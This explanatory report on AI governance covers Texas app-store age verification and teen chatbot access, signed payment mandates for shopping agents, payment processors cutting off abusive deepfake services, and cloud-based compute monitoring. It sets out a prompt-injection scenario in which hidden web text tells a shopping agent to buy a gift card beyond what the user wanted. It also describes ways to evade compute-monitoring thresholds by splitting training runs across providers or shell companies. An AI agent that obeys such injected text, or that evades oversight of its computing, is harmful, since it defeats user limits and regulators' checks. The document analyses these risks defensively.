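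On 6 July the US Supreme Court declined to restore the block. It gave no reasons (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*), so the refusal is weak evidence of what the justices think of the law itself. The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal on 4 August. Swift (2026) reported in *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* that the judges seemed to be considering whether to send the case back to Pitman.

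The Fifth Circuit does not appear to have decided the appeal by early December 2026. Its decision would settle only whether Texas can enforce the law while the district court hears the full case, which CCIA expects to take months or years. Developers therefore have to build systems for a law that the courts may later strike down.

The main question in the case is whether a law about downloading apps regulates speech or commerce. Pitman compared the Act to a law requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's permission before letting a teenager in. The Act covers a range of apps, including newspapers and e-book readers, but exempts certain emergency services and college admissions tests from parental consent, which he took as favouring some subjects over others. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that it has chosen the least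 restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. He thought Texas failed this test because the law restricts dictionary and weather apps along with social media, when the state could have regulated only apps with features it had shown to be addictive.

The Fifth Circuit saw an app listing as an offer to do business. Even with a free app, the user gives personal data in exchange, and a child who downloads one accepts terms that may include giving up the right to sue. Commercial speech gets less protection, so Texas would need only a "reasonable fit" between its methods and an important aim. The court thought the law probably met that standard. It also thought Pitman had gone too far by barring Texas from enforcing the law against anyone, when he could have protected only the groups that sued and their members.

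Sellers (2026) reports in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* that Texas's solicitor general, William Peterson, compared app stores to shopping malls at the August hearing and argued that the law concerns contracts between minors and technology companies. In a July filing excerpted in MLex's *Texas AG pushes US appeals court to overturn injunction* (2026), the attorney general objected that the plaintiffs discuss particular apps but want the courts to strike down the whole Act.

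Both comparisons partly fit a chatbot. Downloading one involves a contract and a good deal of personal data, as Texas argues. But people download chatbots to read and write, so a 16-year-old who can't get a parent's consent loses a source of information as well as a product. Texas's argument was weakest on evidence. Pitman noted that the most serious harms before him, including suicides after conversations with chatbots, were described in outside groups' briefs, and that the state had never offered them as its reason for the law. The Fifth Circuit still relied on some of that material.

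A related case about HB 18, an earlier Texas law on social media, could change the outcome. On 28 October, the full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear that case, *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), and threw out a three-judge panel's July opinion. Several of the same plaintiffs brought it, and it raises similar questions about minors and online speech. The full court's reasoning could affect how strictly judges examine SB 2420, the app store law, even though the case concerns a different law.

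### How other states differ

Utah, Louisiana and Alabama have passed similar laws, but with differences that matter to chatbot developers. According to *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), from the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Utah and Louisiana require parental consent the first time a minor opens many of the apps that come with a phone. The Texas law doesn't cover preinstalled apps, so a teenager there can use an AI assistant that came with the phone without parental consent.

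Utah and Louisiana also let a developer ask the app store to keep minors out of its app. This would suit a company whose companion chatbot is meant only for adults, though the store can exclude only users it has identified as minors. Alabama's law, enacted in February 2026, largely follows theirs.

The states also enforce their laws differently. Utah relies entirely on private lawsuits, while Louisiana doesn't allow them. Texas allows them through its general consumer protection law, under which a store can also face penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Only the Texas law was known to be in force by the summer. Sellers reported in August that Louisiana had postponed its law until 2027 and that a legal challenge had delayed enforcement in Utah.

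Apple has opposed requiring app stores to verify ages. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, has urged lawmakers to have parents supply a child's age when they set up the child's account. That would require less sensitive data, but it would not detect a teenager who sets up an account alone and claims to be an adult.

California's AB 1043 puts the age signal in the operating system instead of the app store. In principle, an operating system can report an age to any app on the device, including one installed from outside the store. The developer's dependency would be much the same, since another company would still hold the evidence of age and the signal would still describe an account.

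### Adding the developer's own estimate

A developer can depend less on the app store by estimating users' ages itself, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. The estimate is based on how people use the chatbot, so a false birthdate in an Apple or Google account doesn't directly affect it.

A chatbot has 100,000 accounts, 90,000 held by adults and 10,000 by minors. The store correctly identifies all the adults and 8,000 of the minors but marks the other 2,000 as adults. The developer's age estimator catches 60% of minors, so it finds 1,200 of those 2,000 and misses 800. It also wrongly flags 5% of adults, or 4,500 people, as minors. The table compares four rules the developer could adopt.

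| Rule for giving an account the teen version | Minors left in the adult version | Adults put in the teen version |
|---|---|---|
| The store marks the user as a minor | 2,000 | 0 |
| The estimator flags the user as a minor | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| Either one does | 800 | 4,500 |
| Both do | 5,200 | 0 |

Under the "either" rule, the two checks together leave far fewer minors unprotected than each does alone, even though the estimator is the weaker of the two. But only 21% of the 5,700 accounts that the estimator flags and the store lists as adult belong to minors, so the developer moves nearly four adults into the teen version for every additional minor it protects.

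How much this affects those adults depends on how easily they can get back into the adult version. If they can prove their age to an outside verifier, most will lose only a few minutes, though some will refuse and others will have no suitable document. The developer also creates thousands of new identity checks, which carry a risk of data theft. Some of the 1,200 minors will try to pass the same check. If 10% of the 1,200 succeed with an older brother's licence, the number of minors in the adult version rises from 800 to 920.

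The developer can make the age estimator less sensitive, which would inconvenience fewer adults but miss more minors. The right sensitivity depends on how harmful the adult version would be to a 15-year-old. A chatbot that plays romantic characters needs a more sensitive estimator than one that helps people with spreadsheets.

The example is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the estimator works equally well on all minors. The 2,000 whom the store got wrong aren't a random sample. Some of them lied about their age, and they may also be careful about what they type. If the estimator caught only 30% of this group, it would miss 1,400 instead of 800. A developer that tests its estimator only on teenagers who gave their real age wouldn't detect this lower rate.

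The estimator also provides a second check on the store's age signal, an advantage the table leaves out. A false birthdate in a store account reaches every app that relies on that signal, so it can give a teenager the adult version of every chatbot on the phone. Each such case is a small shared-cause failure. If each developer also runs its own estimator, some of the estimators may catch the error.

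### When the signal and the estimate disagree

If the store marks a user as a minor and the estimator suggests an adult, the developer should normally use the store's label. In the example, the store correctly identified 8,000 minors, and the estimator would mistake 3,200 of them for adults. Letting the estimator overrule the store would put those 3,200 minors in the adult version. Real stores will sometimes mark an adult as a minor, but that adult can correct the account with the store and has good reason to.

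The opposite disagreement is more difficult, and here it helps to know how the store established the age, which Apple tells developers in Texas. Suppose that half of the 90,000 adults in the example have shown an ID to the store, and that 100 of the 2,000 misidentified minors got through that check with somebody else's document. The estimator then flags two very different groups:

| How the store established that the user was an adult | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Share who are minors |
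|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID | 60 | 2,250 | 2.6% |
| Birthdate typed in by the user | 1,140 | 2,250 | 33.6% |

The developer could reasonably ignore the flags in the first group and act on those in the second. Half of the wrongly flagged adults would then keep the adult version, but so would 60 more minors, bringing the total number of minors using it to 860. Without the information about evidence, the developer would have to treat both groups the same way, as it may have to on Android wherever age checks aren't mandatory.

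A wrong flag also does less harm if the developer responds in stages. The developer might switch off romantic roleplay immediately, which most adults would barely notice, and ask for proof of age only when the user tries to switch it back on. If the user proves they are an adult, the developer should record that so the estimator doesn't flag the same person every month.

### Shared devices and browsers

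An app store's age signal describes the account owner, but several people may use the same device. When a mother lends her tablet to her 12-year-old, the chatbot receives a signal that correctly identifies the mother as an adult. Better age checks by the store would not solve this problem. Utah's and Louisiana's laws allow a similar mismatch by letting developers of "family account apps" rely on the main account holder's age.

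The developer's estimator may do better, but shared accounts make it less reliable too. If the daughter asks about fractions and the mother asks about mortgage rates, the account appears to belong to an adult who sometimes asks about primary school maths. An estimator that judged each conversation separately would be more likely to detect the child, though it would have less evidence each time. The developer could also offer separate profiles and protect the adult one with a code, but this works only if the parent sets it up.

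Browsers are a larger gap. A teenager whose parent refuses to let her download a chatbot can often open its website in Safari, which came with the phone. The Texas law applies to apps that people get through an app store on a phone or tablet, so visiting a website on a phone or laptop involves no store check, parental consent or age signal. Pitman cited this gap as an argument against the law, because a rule that is so easy to get around does little for its stated purpose. The Fifth Circuit replied that a state may deal with one part of a problem at a time.

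A developer can partly close the gap by having people sign in. If the teenager uses the same account in the app and on the website, the developer can give her the teen version on both, although the Texas law permits use of the store's data for age protections "on the software application" and doesn't mention websites. She can avoid this by opening a second account in the browser with a false birthdate, or by using a chatbot that doesn't require an account. With a new account, the estimator has no history to use, and there is no store signal to correct a wrong estimate. In the invented example, the estimator alone left 4,000 of the 10,000 minors in the adult version, even with established accounts.

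## Payment limits on AI agents and abusive AI services

A developer often has no agreement with the bank that approves or declines a purchase by one of its AI agents, although it has at least agreed terms with the app stores that send it age signals. Banks, card networks and payment processors can limit the damage when an agent makes a mistake or somebody deceives it. They can also refuse to serve businesses that sell abusive AI tools, such as apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

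### How an agent buys a pair of shoes

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a particular pair of shoes once the price falls below $200. In ordinary online shopping, the shop and the bank assume that a person clicked "buy". When an agent makes the purchase on its own, they need other evidence that the user wanted it.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes one way to provide this evidence. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins. The evidence consists of digitally signed permissions called mandates. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a mandate and whether it has changed since.

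The agent first drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate lists the shops and items the user will accept, and the payment mandate limits the amount, the payee and the card. A screen called the trusted surface shows both to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. Ordinary software has to run this screen, because a language model might misdescribe what the user is signing. The mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's private key.

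When the agent finds the shoes, the shop sends it a signed description of the order. The agent writes and signs the final checkout and payment mandates for that order, then sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card. The provider checks the mandate and returns a token, a restricted substitute for the card number. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks the order and passes the token to its payment processor. The processor sends the payment through the card network to the user's bank.

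| Who checks | What they check | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| The user, on the trusted surface | Whether the limits match what she wants | What the agent will finally choose |
| The wallet | The amount, payee and card | What is in the order |
| The shop | The order against the permitted shops and items | What the user wanted beyond the signed limits |
| The payment processor | Whether the token is for this order | Whether the shop checked the items |
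| The card network and bank | The payment, with the mandate if they receive it | What the user asked the agent to do |

The wallet receives a hash of the order, a short code computed from the text, instead of the order itself. This keeps the user's shopping private, but the wallet can't determine whether the order is for shoes or a gift card. Banks often have even less information. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

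The checks are also less independent than they appear in the table. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, lets one company play several or all of these roles. If a developer supplies the agent, the trusted surface and the wallet, one mistake it makes could defeat three checks.

### When a web page steers the agent to a gift card

AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase much like this one. The user allows the agent to spend up to $200 on one style of women's shoe from one shop, and the shop charges $199. The permission lasts an hour, and the agent uses it after 19 seconds.

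Now suppose the agent, while comparing prices, opens a web page where a scammer has hidden some text. The text tells AI agents to buy a $180 gift card and enter its code on the page to claim a discount. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. Whether it can buy the gift card depends on the limits the user has signed and on where the card is sold.

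| Limits the user signed | Gift card from the scammer's own shop | Gift card from the approved shoe shop |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Allowed | Allowed |
| Amount and payee | Blocked by the wallet | Allowed |
| Amount, payee and item | Blocked by the wallet | Blocked by the shoe shop |

An amount limit keeps the loss below $200 but doesn't stop the scam. A payee limit blocks payments to the scammer's shop, but many honest shops sell gift cards too, so the user also needs a limit on what the agent can buy.

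The item limit works only if the shop enforces it. If the user had limited the amount and the item but not the payee, the scammer's own shop would have to check whether the item was a pair of shoes or a gift card. The wallet would receive a $180 charge and a hash, and would approve the payment. The signed records could later prove that the shop had ignored the limit, but by then the money might be gone.

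Item limits also make agents less useful. AP2 identifies items by product code, and a request for "comfortable black shoes under $200" doesn't have one, so someone has to choose a specific pair before the user signs. The agent can search first and propose a list, or the shop can require the user to come back and confirm the order, but either way the user does more of the shopping.

If the agent reads the scammer's page before it drafts the mandates, it may write the gift card into the permission, and the user then has to notice this on the trusted surface. AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign on the user's behalf, and the key in the sample purchase appears to be a provider's. When the provider signs, the proof that the user wanted the purchase is only the provider's statement that they did.

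Small errors in the software could also weaken the limits. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, so the $200 in the sample is written as 20000. But the example next to the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which appears to be in dollars. A wallet whose programmers followed that example might read 20000 as $20,000.

Repeated purchases are another risk. An agent must not reuse a one-off permission unless its first attempt was rejected. But this rule relies on the agent to follow it, and the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. If the wallet kept no record of used permissions, a deceived agent could buy five gift cards for $900.

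An agent can bypass these limits if it can pay in some other way. If it controls a web browser and has the user's card number, it can type the number into any checkout page. A developer can prevent this by never giving the agent the number. The user could also give the agent a virtual card with its own $200 limit, a compensating control that works even at shops that don't support AP2.

### Restricted payment tokens

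OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed a different system, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). It uses a Shared Payment Token, which lets an agent start a payment with the buyer's permission, according to Stripe's *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*. The token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time. The seller never gets the card number, and a thief who copied the token couldn't spend it with another seller.

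In the shoe example, a token made out to the shoe shop for up to $200 would stop the scammer's shop from charging $180. The token alone would not stop the agent from buying a gift card at the shoe shop, because it doesn't limit which item is bought. ACP was designed mainly for purchases that the user confirms in the chat, so the user is supposed to catch a wrong item. An agent shopping without that confirmation would need another way to check the item.

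ACP gives shops some protection by letting them accept or decline purchases based on the agent or the individual transaction, according to the Agentic Commerce Protocol website. A shoe shop could, for example, refuse to sell gift cards to agents. That would be a sensible default, because gift cards are nearly as good as cash to a thief.

ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which launched alongside ACP, closed in March 2026 after only about a dozen merchants on the shopping platform Shopify had used it, according to the payments company Eco. Few shoppers have therefore tested ACP's safeguards. The protocol has outlasted Instant Checkout, and Stripe lists a specification from April 2026 as the latest version.

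Stripe also sells shops a service that works with several protocols, including Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, which AP2 is designed to work with. Shops therefore don't have to choose between rival systems, but a single fault in how Stripe handles tokens could affect agents from competing developers.

### Who pays for the gift card

A valid signature proves that an agent had permission to spend, but a deceived agent can also produce one. Whether the user gets her $180 back depends partly on the kind of card she used.

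*§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The cardholder owes nothing if a thief orders something online with only the card details. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. If a cardholder gives her card to a relative who spends more than she allowed, she is liable unless she has already told the card company that the relative may no longer use it.

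Under the similar debit card rule in CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives someone access to her account is "fully liable" when that person exceeds the authority given. If a thief is responsible, eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits her liability based on how fast she reports the loss. She owes at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card is gone, and up to $500 if she takes longer. If she fails to report an unauthorized payment within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, there is no cap on her liability for later payments that a report would have prevented. Carelessness alone, such as writing her PIN on the card in the CFPB's example, can't increase these amounts.

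| Who made the $180 purchase | What she may owe on a credit card | What she may owe on a debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief who found her card | At most $50 | At most $50 if she reports the loss promptly, possibly all $180 if not |
| An agent that misunderstood her | $180, unless she wins a dispute over the goods | $180 |
| An agent that a scammer deceived | Unclear | Probably $180, though she has an argument |

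The last row is difficult because regulators wrote these rules for people. The debit card rule defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. The user probably loses whether one says that she made the purchase herself with a faulty tool or that the developer made it, as an organisation to which she had given access.

Her best argument is that the scammer made the purchase. Both rules count some payments obtained by fraud as unauthorised. The debit rule covers a person who "obtained the access device" through fraud, but this scammer never had her card or its number. The credit rule also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. The scammer arguably initiated the purchase by writing the instruction to buy the gift card, although a bank could reply that the agent initiated it. She got no benefit from the purchase, because the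 scammer took the code.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm analysis, regards disputes between users and their banks as largely settled, usually in the bank's favour. That seems right when an agent misjudges what its user wants. The analysis doesn't discuss agents deceived by criminals, where the fraud wording leaves more room for doubt. The card networks have voluntarily promised that cardholders will owe nothing for unauthorised payments, but this doesn't settle which payments are unauthorised.

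Credit card users can also dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice the shop then bears the loss. The shoe shop in the example would lose money even though it sold a genuine gift card to an agent that had permission. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones usually can't.

Businesses have less protection than consumers. Under state law on commercial payments, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment. A company that gives an agent access to its bank account may therefore have no claim against the bank if a scammer deceives the agent.

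According to Goodwin, the main uncertainty is in disputes between the user and the agent's provider, which may be the developer or a deployer. The user could claim that the provider broke its contract or exceeded the authority she gave it. The result would depend on what she asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Her case would be strong if she had signed a mandate for one pair of shoes, but weaker if her request was vague. In Goodwin's example of a vague request, the agent books a flight that meets all the user's stated limits but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags.

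### What regulators and card networks have said

US authorities have not settled who should pay. In June 2026, Kaitlin Asrow, acting head of New York's Department of Financial Services, spoke about the unresolved risks of letting AI agents spend for consumers. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce* predicts that the department will hold the licensed bank or lender responsible, not the software. The law firm infers this from earlier guidance that makes banks responsible for cyber risks at their suppliers. The department has not proposed such a rule for agents.

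In November, a New York enforcement attorney argued instead at a banking conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. The two views are compatible if the bank refunds the shopper and then recovers the money from the AI company, but no rule seems to provide for that. Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, told Payments Dive that the rules for agents' mistakes "are not fully formed yet".

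The card networks have moved faster. According to Goodwin, Visa requires any company that lets users order through AI agents to register with the network, verify users' instructions, enforce limits that match what each user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance. Adams (2026) reported in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that both networks had released products for managing the risks of agents and were working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

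A developer may rely on the payment system to stop a deceived agent, but Visa, under its requirements, relies on the agent's provider to keep the agent within its limits. If each relies on the other, nobody may check whether the agent ordered the right item. Anthropic and Irregular made the same kind of mistake when neither confirmed that the test machines were offline.

A developer that provides its own shopping agent can reduce this risk without waiting for new rules. Goodwin recommends that agents get the user's confirmation before buying from an unusual merchant or spending an unusual amount. This check might miss a $180 gift card from a familiar shoe shop, so the developer should also require confirmation for anything easily turned into cash. Ordinary software should enforce this requirement, because the scammer's text may cause the model to act as if the user has already agreed. The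 bank could take the cruder step of forbidding customers from using its cards with agents.

### Refusing payments to abusive AI services

Some developers release their image models for anyone to download. If someone uses one to run a paid service that turns photographs of people into fake nudes, the developer has no account to suspend. A payment company can still make it hard for the service to collect money.

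Civitai, a website where people share AI image models, lost its card processing in May 2025. Many of the files on the site were small add-ons that let a model generate images of a particular real person. Civitai's rules prohibited sexual images of real people, but users could download an add-on and make such images on their own computers. Civitai told users that the processor was leaving because the site allowed adult AI-generated content.

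In the same week, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, whether sexual or not. The technology news site 404 Media reported that Civitai said it needed the ban to continue talks with other card payment companies. The payment companies therefore brought about a change that earlier criticism had not, though they may not have been the only cause. That week, President Trump also signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request.

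The ban made the add-ons harder to find, but 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where they were free to download. Refusing card payments works best against a business that needs many small payments from ordinary customers, such as a subscription app that undresses people in photographs. It has little effect on volunteers who share files, or on customers willing to pay in cryptocurrency, which Civitai turned to after losing its payment processor. It is also hard to know whether people made fewer abusive images as a result, because many are made on private computers.

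In August 2025, 47 US attorneys general nevertheless wrote to large payment companies, urging them to stop serving sellers of tools for making sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

### Should payment companies decide what people may sell?

Critics object that this gives a few private companies power over lawful trade. A business can lose access to Visa and Mastercard, and with it most of its customers, without a trial and often without a clear explanation. In July 2025, the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid large numbers of adult games after campaigners pressured payment companies. Valve, which owns Steam, said payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to Mastercard's brand. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game and allows all lawful purchases. The game makers had no obvious place to appeal, because each company could say another had made the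 decision.

One reply is that sexual images of real people made without their consent are different from adult games. Many countries have made sharing such images a crime, so a payment company that refuses to help sell them is following a decision legislators have already made. The people in the images have no contract with the service and may not know it exists, and payment companies are among the few firms that can act quickly on their behalf.

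This reply is convincing for an app whose whole purpose is to undress people in photographs, but weaker for a general image site where most of the adult content may be lawful. A payment company could reduce the problem by defining the prohibited conduct narrowly, telling the business what to change, and letting it appeal to someone outside the team that made the decision. At Civitai, a rule against sexual images of real people and the add-ons used to make them would have targeted the abuse. Civitai says its original processor instead objected to adult AI content in general, including images of people who don't exist.

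## Compute monitoring by cloud companies and chipmakers

An abusive AI service that loses its card processing can keep running as long as it has chips. Many such services rent their chips from a cloud company, which could refuse to serve them, as a payment processor can. AI developers depend on such refusals. If a thief ran stolen Claude weights on rented chips, for example, Anthropic would have no account to suspend, but the cloud company could shut off the chips if it noticed. It could do the same if a rival rented chips to train a dangerous model.

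Developers also need someone to monitor how chips are used if they are to slow down together. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training. A government can block only the training it knows about, and a company that postpones a large training run falls behind any competitor that only pretends to postpone its own. Cloud companies and chipmakers, above all Nvidia, are best placed to detect large runs.

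A developer is in a weak position to demand that a cloud company monitor other customers' computing use, because its contract with the company doesn't cover them. If a cloud company told Anthropic how many chips OpenAI was renting, it would be revealing a trade secret. The developer has to assume that somebody is checking, and it might learn of a failure only after the harm was done.

### What a cloud company can observe

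Cloud companies measure usage in order to send bills, so they already have some of the information that compute monitoring needs.

| What the cloud company can observe | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The account holder and payment details | Who is responsible | Whether the account holder is a front for someone else |
| The number of chips | The scale of the work | Whether the customer rents more chips elsewhere |
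| How long the chips run | The most computation they could have done | How much they actually did |
| Traffic between the chips | Whether they are working on one job | What the job is for |

Traffic between chips helps distinguish training from ordinary use. In training, thousands of chips each process part of the data and then combine their results before the next step, so their traffic rises and falls together. Chips that answer users' questions work in smaller groups, and their traffic varies with the time of day. This difference is becoming a less reliable sign of training because of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Much of the computation in that stage goes into generating answers, which looks like ordinary use.

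A cloud company usually can't see the customer's purpose, the training data or how the finished model behaves. It might be able to inspect its machines, but customers rent them on the understanding that it won't, and some encrypt their work. A company that also sells access to a model may monitor prompts and answers, as AWS does for Claude, but this doesn't cover customers who run their own models on rented chips.

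Compute monitoring is better at detecting large training runs than stolen models. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, but a few dozen chips can run a copy, and a thief who rented that many would look like any small software company.

### The 2024 proposal and what followed

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by policy researcher Lennart Heim and co-authors, proposed that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries in regulating AI. Banks already play a similar role in preventing money laundering by checking customers' identities, keeping records and reporting suspicious payments. A cloud company would verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, try to tell whether they were training a model, and add up the computation they used.

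In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department does not appear to have finalised the proposal.

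In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report. If companies need a new law to feel comfortable reporting voluntarily, they presumably have no general duty to report now. The bill does not appear to have passed.

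### How a training run adds up to 10²⁶

Biden's order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, uses the same threshold.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. Together they perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Performing 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.

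A customer who wants to stay under the threshold can split the job between two cloud companies. If the customer uses 5,000 chips at each, each company counts only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so neither has anything to report. Slow data transfer between clouds makes this harder, although newer training methods need to move less data. The customer can also use the companies one after the other, renting all 10,000 chips from the first for 145 days, then copying the half-trained model to the second and finishing it there.

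To catch a customer who splits its computing between two cloud companies, both companies would have to report at a lower threshold, say 10²⁵ operations, to a body that adds up each customer's totals. Banks and hospitals that refuse to let anyone pool their prompts might accept this, since a count of operations reveals much less. But the body would have to know that both reports concern the same customer. A customer who used a different shell company with each cloud company would escape detection unless identity checks also established who owned the shell companies.

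Counting operations also produces false alarms. A popular chatbot running on the same 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁶ operations in the same 289 days just by answering questions, so the monitor has to consider the traffic pattern as well.

Specialised models cause the opposite problem. If a biotech company rents 2,000 of these chips for six weeks, they perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold. The result might be a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, or one that could help someone make a virus more infectious. Biden's order tried to deal with this by setting a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The biotech company's run would be about 30 times that, but a cloud company that can't see the training data can't tell that the lower threshold applies.

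### Most of the 2026 Claude models were below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The disclosure came with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, wrote on X that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many had used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training.

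A cloud company watching for training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the year's models from one of the leading developers. The threshold is based on the assumption that a dangerous model takes an enormous amount of computation to train, but as training methods improve, a developer can get the same capability with less.

| Operations needed | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
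|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 868 days | About 96,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 289 days | About 32,000 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 87 days | About 9,600 |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | About 3,200 |

backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, known as Plan A, would force developers to publish their improvements in training methods, on the theory that this would be safe because someone would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, that theory fails sooner. Another commenter in the same discussion concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause couldn't last as long.

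A third commenter, Vladimir Nesov, was less pessimistic. The claim covers only "most" of the models, so the strongest ones, Fable and Mythos, may have used more computation. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods have since cut the requirement to about a third. These are an outsider's estimates, but the reasoning is sound. The first developer to reach a new level of capability usually needs more computation than those that follow, so a fixed threshold may detect the first and miss the rest. It would give governments some warning before a capability spreads but wouldn't prevent the spread.

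Lowering the threshold would help for a while. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify the general-purpose models it presumes to be riskiest. But many more companies can afford 3,200 chips than 32,000, so the monitor would have more innocent customers to investigate, and the threshold would have to be lowered again the next time methods improved.

The alternative is to measure something closer to capability. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which a developer could presumably use to make a model much more capable. A cloud company could also do little to enforce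 such a limit, because it can count chips from the outside but would need access to the model to measure loss. An agreement based on loss would therefore require either inspectors at the developer or a good deal of trust.

### Renting chips that a company may not buy

US law now requires some data centres to check their customers, but for a different purpose. Since October 2022, export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but they did not restrict rentals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that was not allowed to buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

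The bureau narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Anyone exporting advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a significant volume of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such a customer after it has received the chips, it needs a licence then. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The bureau decides applications case by case.

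According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across linked ones. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that reaches 1,000 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, so more than 750 of these chips would exceed the threshold.

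At the same 40% use, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule is far stricter than a 10²⁶ threshold for training runs. It is also easier to apply, because a data centre operator knows how many chips a customer wants before the work starts but can count operations only as the work proceeds.

A customer might still get around the limit by splitting the work, for example by renting 700 chips from each of 15 data centres with different owners. The rule counts data centres together if their networks let them share work and data as a unified whole, but it is unclear whether this includes data centres that only the customer has connected. The bureau is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and the counting method.

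The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to decide what to show people. Some large Chinese internet companies both run recommender systems and train language models. To apply the exemption, a data centre operator has to know what the customer's chips are doing, which it usually can't observe.

The rule's larger limitation for AI safety is that it depends on where a customer's parent company is based. It does not require a licence for an American criminal with stolen weights or a European start-up training a reckless model on 20,000 chips, so it does not help a developer worried about either.

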